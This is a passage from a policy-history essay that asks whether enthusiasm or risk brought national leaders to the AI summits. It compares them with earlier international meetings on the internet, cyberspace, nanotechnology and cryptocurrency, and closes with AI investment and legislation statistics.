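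The comparison suggests that concern about risk is not enough by itself to bring leaders together. It does not prove that commercial excitement was also needed, because AI was more urgent and better known. Companies were already training more powerful models in 2023, while in 2024 the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and knew of nobody trying to build one. Millions of voters had used a chatbot, but few had heard of mirror life. A better test would be whether leaders met after a laboratory announced that it was close to making a mirror bacterium, because the danger would then be urgent but there would still be very little money in mirror life.

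## The internet

People who defend the AI summits sometimes say that governments never held one for the internet and that everyone has suffered as a result. Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, argued this soon after he attended the Bletchley summit. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, he wrote that no "Bletchley type conversation" about the internet had taken place a generation earlier.

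Governments had met about the internet many times, and national leaders attended some of the meetings. The early meetings were mostly about growth, schools and access for poor countries. Security became a leading subject later, in a series of conferences that Britain started in 2011. That series had much in common with the AI summits, and it stopped after six years.

### Brussels and Okinawa

At their summit in Naples in July 1994, the G7 leaders told their ministers to hold a conference on the "information society", then a term for a world in which people work, learn and trade over computer networks. The ministers met in Brussels on 25 and 26 February 1995. The web had about 16 million users that year, according to a statement to Parliament by the British foreign secretary, William Hague (2011).

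A round table of 45 business leaders opened the conference, according to CORDIS's *G7 Ministerial Conference on the Information Society*. The ministers agreed on eight principles, and the first two listed in the G7's *Chair's Conclusions* (1995) are competition and private investment. They also launched eleven pilot projects, including electronic libraries and museums, remote medicine and an online marketplace for small companies. Before leaving for Brussels, the British minister Ian Taylor told the UK Parliament that he would stress the importance of opening the infrastructure market. The ministers hoped that developing countries could "leapfrog" stages of technology, and a conference on that subject followed in South Africa in May 1996.

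Leaders took up the subject themselves in July 2000, at the yearly summit of the G8 (the G7 and Russia) in Okinawa, Japan. American technology shares had peaked four months earlier. In the *Okinawa Charter on Global Information Society*, the leaders called information technology one of "the most potent forces in shaping the twenty-first century". They wanted governments to avoid undue regulation and to keep customs duties off electronic transmissions for the time being. They also set up a taskforce on the "digital divide" between people with and without access. Officials, companies and non-profit groups held its first meeting in Tokyo that November, according to the G7 Research Group's *First Meeting of the G8 Digital Opportunity Taskforce* (2000).

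The charter drew on proposals that businesses had made through the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. TUAC credited its own members with getting social issues into the text. Other campaigners objected that poor countries had far more urgent needs than computers, as Kakuchi (2000) reported in *G-8 Vows to Curb ‘Digital Divide’, Critics Unimpressed*.

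Governments were clearly seeking benefits at both meetings, which also show how much attention enthusiasm alone could win for the subject. At the height of the dot-com boom, leaders gave the internet a charter and a taskforce at a summit they would have held anyway. The G20 treated AI in much the same way in 2019, before it was widely known.

### The World Summit on the Information Society

The United Nations held a summit centred on the internet in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The official subject also covered telephones and broadcasting. About 50 heads of state, heads of government and vice-presidents attended each part, most of them from developing countries.

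The leaders came to Geneva because poor countries still had few internet connections. The timing does not suggest that excitement brought them together. Members of the ITU proposed the summit in 1998, during the boom, but the UN General Assembly approved it only in December 2001, after the boom had collapsed. By the time the leaders arrived, investors had lost interest in many internet companies.

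Poor countries wanted money and internet access. Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, proposed a Digital Solidarity Fund to pay for their networks. Rich countries preferred to rely on private investment and existing aid, so governments settled for a voluntary fund, which attracted little money.

 Agreement of any kind came slowly. Diplomats put square brackets around wording that they have not yet settled, and six months before the Geneva meeting the whole of WSIS's *Draft declaration of Principles* (2003) was still inside them. (WSIS is the summit's usual abbreviation.)

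A dispute about domain names then took over much of the negotiation. When someone types an address such as un.org, computers look it up in a hierarchy of directories. Whoever controls the top directory decides which endings, such as .com or .fr, exist and who runs them. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, managed the top directory under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, so the US government had final authority over a system that every country used.

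China, Brazil and several other developing countries wanted governments to supervise the system jointly, probably through the UN. The United States refused, arguing that political control would bring censorship and slow the technology down. Governments could not agree in Geneva, so they gave the question to a working group. In Tunis they left ICANN in charge and created the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly discussion open to governments, companies and campaigners, with no power to decide anything. The American government gave up its supervising role in 2016.

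Countries that had come to ask for access to the internet ended up asking for a share of control over it as well. Many of the same governments made both requests about AI at the UN Global Dialogue in 2026.

The General Assembly reviewed the summit's results after twenty years and adopted a new text by consensus on 17 December 2025. According to Tanner and colleagues, the text reaffirmed the WSIS Forum, an annual UN meeting, as the main place for governments and others to work on the summit's goals. At the 2026 forum, participants discussed plans for each goal, revised indicators and a two-yearly cycle of reports. The work is slow, rarely makes the news and remains unfinished, with 2.2 billion people still offline in 2026. But UN agencies with permanent staff organise the forum, so it does not depend on a new country volunteering each time.

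### Britain's conferences on cyberspace

Hague proposed a different kind of meeting at the Munich Security Conference in February 2011. He wanted countries to discuss "rules of the road" for behaviour in cyberspace, according to *Destination India for Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*, a history of the resulting conferences by the Indian defence institute IDSA. The first conference took place in London on 1 and 2 November 2011, when the web already had nearly 2 billion users. The Bletchley summit took place exactly twelve years later.

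IDSA describes the conference as a response to Russia and China, which wanted each state to have authority over the internet within its borders. In September 2011, those two countries, with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, submitted a draft code of conduct to the UN. Hague had spoken in Munich seven months earlier, so the draft cannot have given him the idea for the conference, but the older disagreement behind it probably did. In his opening statement, which IDSA quotes, Hague openly sought supporters. He hoped to persuade more countries and internet users that cyberspace needed norms, meaning shared expectations of behaviour that are not law.

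The agenda covered both opportunities and dangers from the start. The chair's statement, *London Conference on Cyberspace* (2011), lists five themes: economic growth, social benefits, safe and reliable access, international security, and cybercrime. Delegates had "no appetite" for legally binding agreements on security. They also saw little need for a new cybercrime treaty, because the Budapest Convention already existed. David Cameron, the prime minister, and Joe Biden, then the American vice-president, gave opening addresses, but most governments sent ministers or officials. In *Foreign Secretary opens the London Conference on Cyberspace*, Hague said the conference was "not a traditional summit between governments", because companies and campaign groups were also taking part.

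The conference then passed from host to host.

| Date | Host city | Attendance | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | London | More than 700 people from 60 countries | Chair's statement |
| October 2012 | Budapest | About 700 experts, and nearly 20 heads of state and ministers | British plan for a centre on cybersecurity skills |
| October 2013 | Seoul | 43 participants of ministerial rank | Seoul Framework, agreed by participants |
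| April 2015 | The Hague | Ministers from 21 countries | Chair's statement and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise |
| November 2017 | New Delhi | Close to 4,000 people by the hosts' count, including 26 ministers | Chair's statement |

Doubts about the purpose of the London Process conferences appeared early. In Budapest, European governments stressed human rights, and the Chinese representative asked whether he had come to a human rights conference or a cybersecurity one. After two days of discussion, the direction of the series was less clear than before, according to CircleID's *The London Process Arrived in Budapest* (2012).

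The South Koreans did better by writing a text in advance and getting participants to agree to it. They also added capacity-building as a sixth theme. But Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of American surveillance a few months earlier, which made it harder for Western governments to lecture others about an open internet.

The Dutch put in the most work, preparing for two years, budgeting €15 million and supporting 13 preparatory events around the world. They also used the occasion to promote Dutch technology companies. Russia and China still sent hardly any officials beyond diplomats who were already nearby. The main result in The Hague was the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their skills and began with 42 members, including 29 countries.

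Mexico was supposed to host the fifth conference but withdrew, and India took over with less than a year to prepare. The conference's theme was "cyber4all", and many governments from the Global South attended. India was the first host from outside the OECD, according to Global Partners Digital's *GCCS2017* (2017). The Indian government had planned a "Delhi Declaration", but governments could not agree on one, so India issued a chair's statement that did not mention human rights. Only 5% of participants came from universities and civil society, and some local groups could not get an invitation.

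At a session the following month, Sunil Abraham, who ran an Indian research centre on the internet, said he was disappointed that the government had promoted its online public services instead of a cybersecurity agenda, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017). Kaja Ciglic of Microsoft complained at the same session that a panel on critical infrastructure had consisted of five companies giving sales pitches, according to the Internet Governance Forum's rough transcript, *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017).

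### Why there was no sixth conference

Global Partners Digital expected the next conference in 2019. *Reflections on a Global and Cyber heavy week at GCCS and GFCE* (Kolkman, 2017) noted that the host was still unknown in December 2017. No host came forward, and the series simply stopped. The reasons therefore have to be partly inferred, but past participants could already see several weaknesses.

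Ciglic thought part of the problem was that a new government took over every two years with almost no overlap. Each host had to learn the job from scratch, and had less time if the previous host was late in finding a successor. She also feared that the series would become just another general internet conference. Matthew Shears, whose organisation had helped to run the session, asked whether the model was out of date.

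Governments had also begun discussing the subject in other forums. A UN group of experts on cybersecurity failed to reach agreement in 2017. The General Assembly responded the next year by creating two sets of talks, one backed by Russia and the other by the United States, according to IDSA's *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*. Governments eventually replaced these talks with a permanent UN body, which the General Assembly approved without a vote on 1 December 2025 (Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*). The new body held its first session in March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*.

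Work on skills also continued elsewhere. The forum founded in The Hague helped to organise a 2023 conference in Ghana, which the World Bank's *Global Conference on Cyber Capacity Building (GC3B)* (2024) describes. Governments therefore kept paying attention to cybersecurity after the London series ended. William Hague had told delegates in 2011 that the debate needed a "permanent and continuous footing", as the Arms Control Association's *Cyber Norms Mulled at London Meeting* reported, and it got one at the UN fourteen years later.

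Many bodies in this field survive without the power to produce binding agreements, so the lack of such agreements does not seem enough to explain why the London series ended, even though The Cipher Brief described the series as unable to produce commitments from states. *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* (Sukumar, Broeders and Kello, 2024) defines an informal body as one with neither a founding treaty nor a permanent secretariat, and nearly all the cybersecurity bodies it identifies fit that description. The UN group of experts met in six rounds from 2004, although its recommendations were voluntary and it had no secretariat of its own. The General Assembly could renew the group, but nobody had a duty to call the next London conference.

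The comparison with AI is uncomfortably close in places.

| | Cyberspace conferences | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | British foreign secretary | British prime minister |
| Approximate months between meetings | 11, 12, 18, 31 | 7, 9, 12, 16 (to Geneva) |
| Early agenda | Norms, crime, growth and rights | Safety of frontier AI |
| Later emphasis | Skills and wider access | Investment, skills and wider access |
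| Texts | Mostly statements by the chair | Voluntary declarations that governments endorse |
| Future hosts | Two named in 2011, none in late 2017 | Two named, for 2027 and 2028 |

South Korea and India hosted meetings in both the AI summit series and the earlier series of cyberspace conferences. Each time, South Korea widened the agenda and India made access the main theme, which supports the view that hosts shape an agenda more than events do. The gaps between meetings have also lengthened in both series. High attendance at the AI summits doesn't show that they will continue, because the last cyberspace conference was the largest.

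The AI summits do have some advantages. National leaders attend, and companies send their chief executives. Countries have also volunteered as hosts well in advance, which IDSA recommended for the London series in January 2017, when it already called that series "moribund". But a host can withdraw, as Mexico did, and nobody has the job of finding a replacement for the AI summits. If they stop, the testing institutes and the scientific report may well outlast them, as the forum on cyber expertise outlasted the London series.

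### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. People copied the video faster than companies could remove it, and Facebook said it had taken down 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours.

Two months later, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and President Macron brought national leaders and technology companies together in Paris. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight companies endorsed the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary promises. Governments agreed to enforce their laws against terrorist material online. The companies agreed to examine whether their algorithms led people to such material, and to make it harder to upload and broadcast. The Trump administration declined to join, citing freedom of speech, but the Biden administration joined in 2021.

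This leaders' meeting was about one harm, and there was little money to be made from it. The leaders met because of the attack, which was a focusing event in Birkland's narrow sense. No leader had called a meeting over the birth of gene-edited babies four months before the attack, a danger that each government could deal with at home. New Zealand could do little alone about American platforms, so Ardern needed other governments' support to get the companies' attention.

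A horrifying event explains why leaders met about this subject, but they met so quickly partly because Macron was already hosting technology executives in Paris that week.

The Call also lasted longer than one might expect from its modest text. New Zealand and France continued to lead it rather than pass it to a new host each year, and its supporters kept to the original subject. In 2024 the two governments handed the work to an independent foundation.

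### Did governments come too late?

Martin wrote that the internet's designers had not thought about security, and that this now leads to cyberattacks and other harm every day. He cited Vinton Cerf, who helped write one of the internet's basic protocols (the rules computers use to exchange data). Cerf recalled that he and his colleagues did not know they were building a "digital superhighway" and did not expect people to abuse it on purpose. Martin saw the Bletchley summit as a chance for governments and companies to discuss AI's risks before the same thing happened again.

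The dates support only part of this. Governments had been discussing the security of computer networks for a long time:

- The OECD issued guidelines on the security of information systems in 1992.
- In Brussels in 1995, the ministers promised to work together to make networks more secure. This was one of 20 commitments, and none of the eleven pilot projects dealt with it.
- In 2000 the G8 held a conference in Paris for governments and industry on "Safety and Confidence in Cyberspace". The leaders praised it in the Okinawa Charter, where one paragraph out of 19 covers crime, hacking and viruses.
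- Countries began to sign the Budapest Convention, a binding treaty on cybercrime, in 2001.
- The UN's first group of experts on cybersecurity started work in 2004.

The Paris conference of 2000 sounds very much like a "Bletchley type conversation", although leaders did not attend. So Martin is wrong if he means that governments and companies never met to discuss the risks. He is right that security was a minor subject at the meetings that leaders attended. In 1995 and 2000, leaders worried more about missing the benefits, and they deliberately left most decisions to the market.

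He is also right that the talks came after the design. Cerf and Robert Kahn published their protocol in 1974, and the network adopted it in 1983. Even the Brussels ministers met twelve years too late to influence that choice. But a summit early enough to change the basic design would have required leaders to foresee what the designers themselves did not, and it is hard to imagine a prime minister calling one in 1974 about a research network with a few dozen computers.

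AI was already widely used when governments met at Bletchley in November 2023. OpenAI reported that month that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users, roughly six times the number of people who used the web in 1995. AI does offer governments one advantage over the internet, because companies keep replacing their models and can add a safety measure to the next one. Changing an internet protocol requires updating millions of connected machines.

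Much of the damage since then has come from faulty software rather than the original protocols, and governments could have acted on that at any time. In London in 2011, delegates agreed that industry should make more secure devices and that customers needed help recognising them. Speakers also thought that governments should start by encouraging companies to regulate themselves. These discussions were not enough, and twelve years later Martin was still asking for products that are secure by design, with makers who are liable when they are not.

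Martin's history of cybersecurity shows the same difficulty. He recalled that governments once concentrated on a "Cyber 9/11" or a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", catastrophes that never came. They acted in good faith, he wrote, but paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws behind data theft, intimidation and disrupted public services. By his account, governments did worry about the internet, but about the wrong danger. He feared that talk of human extinction could misdirect their attention in the same way on AI.

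## Nanotechnology and cryptocurrency

In January 2000, two months before American technology shares peaked, President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative. Nanotechnology is the making and use of structures measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A few atoms side by side are about a nanometre wide. At that size a material can become stronger, more reactive or better at conducting electricity.

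Governments funded much of the nanotechnology boom of the 2000s, while private investors funded the cryptocurrency boom that peaked in 2021. No leader called a summit about either, although both booms seemingly should have led to one if enthusiasm explains the AI summits.

### Public money and a trillion-dollar forecast

Roco (2005) estimated in *International Perspective on Government Nanotechnology Funding in 2005* that government spending on nanotechnology research had grown about ninefold in eight years.

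| Government spending, $ million | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 116 | 465 | 1,081 |
| EU countries and Switzerland | 126 | 225 | 1,050 |
| Japan | 120 | 465 | 950 |
| All others | 70 | 380 | 1,000 |
| Total | 432 | 1,535 | 4,081 |

Mihail Roco advised the US National Science Foundation and chaired the committee that coordinated the American nanotechnology programme, so he had an interest in portraying a close race. But other countries were spending heavily. At least 60 had started work in the field, and in 2004 Japan and South Korea each spent roughly twice as much per person as the United States. A presidential panel's first review of the American programme, in 2005, concentrated on competitiveness, according to SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy.

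Companies also funded nanotechnology. Nanowerk's *Ten things you should know about nanotechnology* estimates private funding at $7 billion in 2007 but does not explain where the figure comes from.

The best-known forecast came from the National Science Foundation, which predicted in 2000 that annual worldwide sales of products with nanotechnology in their key components would reach $1 trillion by 2015. It expected the industries making them to need about two million workers. Banks and research firms later published similar forecasts. The $1 trillion figure overstates nanotechnology's contribution because it covers the whole price of each product, not just the part nanotechnology adds, so a laptop with one nanoscale component would count in full.

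American funding for nanotechnology continued after the excitement faded. It totaled nearly $10 billion between 2001 and the 2009 budget, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Research and Development Funding in the President's 2009 Budget*. Bergeson and Hutton report that the total had passed $45 billion by the 2025 budget request.

If governments hold summits to gain from a profitable technology, nanotechnology was a good candidate for one. Governments expected the industry to be enormous and were competing for it.

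### The fear of grey goo

Nanotechnology also came with a prediction of catastrophe. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines called assemblers that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He calculated that if one could copy itself in 1,000 seconds and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they could find enough material. People called this scenario "grey goo".

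Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide public in 2000. His *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. According to The Register (2000), his main concern was that the products of these technologies might copy themselves destructively. He thought people should consider giving up research that was too dangerous. The science writer Philip Ball describes how some environmental groups then called for a moratorium on nanotechnology, and how Martin Rees, Britain's astronomer royal, speculated about a nanotechnological Armageddon.

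Politicians paid some attention. The British government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. In 2003, the US Congress passed a law requiring the nanotechnology programme to consider ethical and environmental concerns. The law even mentioned the possible use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", twenty years before the Bletchley summit.

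Most experts did not believe in grey goo. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler could not work as Drexler imagined. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around the atoms they were meant to place, and they would also be too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that enzymes in living cells assemble molecules without fingers. The two men never agreed, but many participants at a British workshop in 2003 sided with Smalley and thought self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003).

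Drexler himself then played down the danger. In June 2004 he published a paper arguing that factories could make things at the molecular scale without self-replicating machines. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that he still thought runaway replicators were possible in theory, but people were unlikely to build one by accident if they had no need for it.

The money was going to much more ordinary work, and most early products were coatings, particles and stronger materials. John Marburger, President Bush's science adviser, called this a branch of chemistry with a "flashy name". He dismissed self-replicating machines as science fiction and complained that the field had acquired a "cult-like following" in the 1990s.

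Marburger was responsible for a programme worth about $1 billion a year, so he had reason to calm people down. The British experts are more convincing because they also raised a concern unwelcome to the industry. They wanted more research on whether carbon nanotubes and other tiny particles could damage people's health. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee was more cautious than Marburger about the long term, concluding that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would be able to do.

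The experts' view made the subject a lower political priority. A president who held a summit on grey goo in 2004 would have had to overrule his own science adviser. The remaining danger was that some particles might be toxic, like asbestos, and governments already had staff to deal with toxic substances. Sunak was in nearly the opposite position in 2023, because the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the warning about extinction.

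### What governments convened

Officials from 25 countries and the European Union met in Alexandria, Virginia, on 17 and 18 June 2004, six days after Drexler's paper appeared. The National Science Foundation paid for the meeting and Roco convened it. According to the meeting's report, *International Dialogue on Responsible Research and Development of Nanotechnology* (2004), participants attended "in their individual capacity", so they could speak freely but could not commit their governments. The blog Soft Machines called the guest list impressive but described the guests as "science administrators". Marburger was among the most senior guests.

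Someone asked whether governments should consider a moratorium, and no participant knew of a country that was considering one. Most of the discussion was about practical problems. Laboratories used different names and tests for the same materials, which made their results hard to compare. Poor countries would receive nanotechnology products but could not afford to study whether the products were toxic.

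Roco proposed an "international consultative board for responsible nanotechnology". Other participants warned that governments might be reluctant to create a new institution and suggested using the G8, the UN or the OECD instead. The participants agreed only to form a group to prepare further talks, and officials met again in Tokyo in 2006 and Brussels in 2008.

Campaigners thought this was far too little. The ETC Group's *26 Governments Tiptoe Toward Global Nano Governance* (2004) pointed out that hundreds of products were already on sale and that no rules dealt specifically with nanotechnology. The group was right about the rules, but Marburger answered that existing American law was broad enough if the agencies did their job.

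The OECD soon took over the safety work. According to the IRGC's *Nanotechnology Conference Report*, a July 2006 conference of experts from industry, government and campaign groups advised governments to work through existing bodies such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization because this would be quicker. That September the OECD council created a Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials under its Chemicals Committee. The working party first met six weeks later.

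The OECD's working party on nanomaterials could start quickly because the OECD already had a system for chemicals, so it did not need to invent a purpose, find a host or persuade members to attend. Since 1981, member countries have accepted each other's safety tests if laboratories follow agreed methods, which saves companies from repeating them. The working party had to find out which methods also worked for particles whose effects depend on their size and shape. Willis (2008), in *OECD Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials*, lists all 30 OECD countries as participants, with China, Russia, Brazil and others as observers.

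In 2007 the OECD added a second working party on nanotechnology, under its science committee, to deal with policies for developing and using the technology (OECD 2013). One group of officials therefore dealt mainly with harm and another mainly with innovation, so neither subject could displace the other in the way that investment later displaced safety at the AI summits.

The work was slow, however, and it was 2013 before the OECD council recommended that governments apply their existing chemicals rules to nanomaterials, with changes where necessary. Marburger had expected much the same in 2004, but officials needed years of testing to find out how far he was right.

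### The cryptocurrency boom

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can send to each other without a bank. A network of computers keeps a shared record, called a blockchain, of who owns what. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, started in 2009.

The total value of all these tokens first reached about $3 trillion in November 2021. It has moved violently since then.

| Date | Approximate total value |
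|---|---|
| November 2021 | $3 trillion |
| End of 2022 | $0.8 trillion |
| October 2025 | More than $4 trillion |
| 22 September 2026 | Just over $3 trillion |
| 4 December 2026 | $1.95 trillion |

Daodu's *The Crypto Market Surpasses $3 Trillion* (2026) gives the September figure, and The Business Times' *Crypto market value sinks below US$2 trillion on AI, quantum panic* (2026) gives the December one. Any such total is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. Investors paid in much less than the total, and could not take the full amount out at once.

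For years governments did not think the cryptocurrency market was large enough to be dangerous. In March 2018 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which watches for threats to the world's financial system, told the G20's finance ministers that crypto-assets had been worth less than 1% of world output even at their recent peak. The ministers asked for further monitoring. They worried mainly that criminals would use the tokens to hide money.

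### Libra

Facebook changed their minds in June 2019 by announcing Libra, a currency to be run from Switzerland with partners that included Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. Libra was to be a "stablecoin", a token whose managers would keep its value steady by holding ordinary currencies and government bonds to back it. If many of Facebook's more than two billion users kept their savings in Libra, central banks in smaller countries could lose control of their money supply, and a rush to sell the tokens could spread panic to banks.

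Finance ministers reacted within days. France, which held the G7 presidency that year, had Benoît Cœuré, a senior official at the European Central Bank, lead a working group. In September the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said he could not allow Libra in Europe. In October the working group concluded that no global stablecoin should start until its backers had dealt with the legal and regulatory risks. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had left the project by then. The remaining backers renamed it Diem, never launched it, and sold what was left in early 2022.

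Without a leaders' summit, officials thus helped stop one of the world's most powerful companies from releasing a product. They could do this because payment businesses need licences, and the partners did not want to risk losing theirs. AI companies in 2023 needed no licence to release a model, so Sunak had to ask for their cooperation.

### How the financial bodies took over

Two existing bodies divided most of the work. The first was the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. In 2018 and 2019 it extended its rules for banks to businesses that trade or store cryptocurrency. Under its "travel rule", an exchange that sends tokens worth more than about $1,000 must pass on the names of the sender and the recipient. The standards are not a treaty, but the FATF has other governments review each country's laws, and it publishes a "grey list" of places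 with serious weaknesses. A country on the list can find it harder to attract foreign money.

The FSB dealt with the danger to financial stability. After the Libra announcement, the G20 asked it to study stablecoins, and in October 2020 the FSB published ten recommendations. It later issued recommendations for the wider crypto market, on the principle that the same activity with the same risk should face the same rules.

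The G20's leaders mostly gave their approval. In Osaka in June 2019, less than two weeks after the Libra announcement, they promised to apply the FATF's standards and asked for more advice on other risks. They also welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Cryptocurrency and AI each got a short passage in a long communiqué, so the two had about the same political rank in 2019.

They were still in that position in November 2022, when FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, collapsed with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. The collapse was a focusing event in Birkland's narrow sense. G20 leaders met in Bali four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy and only welcomed the FSB's plans. They endorsed the FSB's final recommendations in New Delhi in September 2023. Two months later, several of the same governments sent leaders or ministers to a special summit on AI.

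Cryptocurrency had an enthusiastic host but never got a summit. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, and in May 2022 its president, Nayib Bukele, used a meeting on financial inclusion to promote it to central bankers and regulators, rather than presidents, from 44 countries. A small country with a large debt could offer other leaders little reason to come, which suggests that a host's ambition leads to a summit only when the guests also want something.

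### When an existing body is enough

An existing international body can take on a new technology most easily when officials can treat the technology as a new example of something familiar. A nanoparticle is a kind of chemical, and a cryptocurrency exchange does much of what a bank or stockbroker does. The body already has permanent staff, members who meet, and some way to check whether its advice is followed or to reward those who follow it. Leaders can approve the results at a meeting they would hold anyway.

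In November 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions warned that blockchains would be harder than other systems to protect against future quantum computers, because nobody can order a decentralised network to upgrade. Securities regulators had recognised the problem before most investors did. *Crypto market value plunges below $2 trillion after big tech encryption warning* (2026) reports that the market lost about $200 billion in a day that December over the same fear.

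A problem can remain unsolved even when an international body is responsible for it. FTX's customers lost access to their money while officials were still writing recommendations. In 2025 the FATF found only 40 of the 138 jurisdictions it had assessed largely compliant with its cryptocurrency standards. An existing body makes a summit less necessary mainly because politicians can refer the subject to it.

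Several existing bodies could have taken on AI in 2023, but none specialised in frontier models, and no equivalent of a chemicals regulator had tested them. A new meeting was therefore more useful for AI than it would have been for nanotechnology, but it was not the only option. The OECD could have set up a working party on frontier AI, with China as an observer, as it had for nanomaterials. However, such a body would probably have taken years to produce common tests, and Sunak would have had no date on which to gather leaders and company heads.

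Some standing bodies were themselves created at leaders' summits. The G7's leaders created the FATF in Paris in 1989, and the G20's leaders created the FSB in London in April 2009, during the financial crisis. Cryptocurrency may have needed no summit of its own partly because leaders had already set up the institutions at earlier ones.

### Is AI simply bigger?

Defenders of the enthusiasm explanation can say that these booms were too small to be a fair test. Perhaps leaders meet over any boom that is big enough, and only AI has been big enough so far. The table compares nanotechnology and cryptocurrency with AI in 2023, because later spending cannot explain why the first summit was held. All amounts are in 2023 dollars, adjusted using US consumer prices.

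| Measure | Nanotechnology | Cryptocurrency | AI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian research funding | $1.3 billion (2005) | No comparable programme | $1.8 billion |
| Private investment in a year | $10 billion (2007) | $37 billion (2021) | $96 billion, including $25 billion for generative AI |
| Most quoted large number | $1.8 trillion in yearly sales, forecast for 2015 | $3.3 trillion market value (2021) | $2.6–4.4 trillion in yearly gains, forecast for generative AI |

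The AI investment figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, and the forecast comes from the consultancy McKinsey. The cryptocurrency investment figure is based on venture capital data from Galaxy Digital, a cryptocurrency company.

None of the rows compares exactly the same thing. The nanotechnology investment figure includes companies' own research, while the AI figure leaves out what Google, Microsoft and others spent on theirs, so the true gap is wider. The last row mixes sales, market value and economic gains, so it is only a guide to the numbers politicians were hearing.

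Even so, the objection is weaker for 2023 than it would be for 2026. Private investors put about two and a half times as much into AI in 2023 as into cryptocurrency in 2021, but they put less into generative AI, which had caused the excitement, than into cryptocurrency. The American government's research budgets for nanotechnology and AI were of similar size. Crypto.com, an exchange with an incentive to give a high figure, estimated that 295 million people owned cryptocurrency at the end of 2021, about three times the number of weekly users OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in November 2023.

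AI spending has since grown far beyond either of the earlier booms. That growth may help explain why the later summits attracted so many companies and investors, but it came too late to explain a decision Sunak made in the spring of 2023.

A more difficult objection is that summits may depend on the kind of enthusiasm rather than the amount. Governments were excited about nanotechnology, but most voters hardly noticed it. Cryptocurrency was often popular with the public but unwelcome to governments, and millions of people bought tokens that finance ministries disliked. AI in 2023 had both popular attention and official hopes, and perhaps leaders need both before they will attend a special summit. However, the internet had both in 2000, and leaders gave it a charter at their usual yearly meeting instead of holding a separate summit.

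These cases don't rule out a threshold of enthusiasm that only AI has crossed. That threshold would have to lie above the enthusiasm that accompanied a $3 trillion cryptocurrency market and below the level AI had reached by mid-2023. Anyone proposing it would also have to explain why crossing it would lead governments to hold a separate summit instead of giving the subject more space in the G20's communiqué.

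## Enthusiasm, warnings and government attention to AI

If enthusiasm for AI crossed some threshold by mid-2023, yearly figures should show it. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) collects many such figures in its annual AI Index, including investment in AI companies and the number of times lawmakers mention AI.

The figures below for investment, witnesses in Congress and American public spending come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Investment includes private funding, mergers, minority stakes and share offerings, and public spending means grants and contracts. The counts of laws and the newer count of mentions come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

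| Year | Corporate investment in AI, $ billion | US public spending on AI, $ billion | Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | Mentions of AI in legislatures | AI laws passed | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 34 | 0.1 | – | About 200 (new count) | 1 | – |
| 2017 | 54 | 0.3 | 5 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 80 | 0.5 | – | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 103 | 0.8 | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 222 | 1.2 | – | – | – | – |
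| 2021 | 361 | 2.4 | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 253 | 4.0 | 18 | 1,247 (old count) | Over 40 | – |
| 2023 | 201 | 4.9 | 131 | 2,175 (old), 1,557 (new) | 30 | Bletchley Park |
| 2024 | 253 | 5.9 | – | 1,889 (new count) | 40 | Seoul |
| 2025 | 582 | – | 102 | – | – | Paris |
| 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | New Delhi |

The two counts of mentions are not comparable. The older one comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024). In the newer one, a parliamentary session counts once, however often speakers mention AI. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted laws only in the G20 countries and found 11. It published no figure for mentions that year.

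Use of AI is harder to track over ten years because the AI that companies used in 2017 was a very different product. In McKinsey surveys reproduced by Stanford HAI, 55% of organisations said they used AI in 2023, 78% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. By early 2026 OpenAI was earning about $25 billion a year and Anthropic $19 billion, and in September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's figure was near $70 billion. Most of this growth came after the Bletchley summit.

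Governments also published dozens of national AI strategies before ChatGPT appeared, starting with Canada's in 2017. According to Stanford HAI, more than half of the new strategies in 2024 came from emerging economies. It warns that a published strategy is evidence of what a government intends, not of what it has done.

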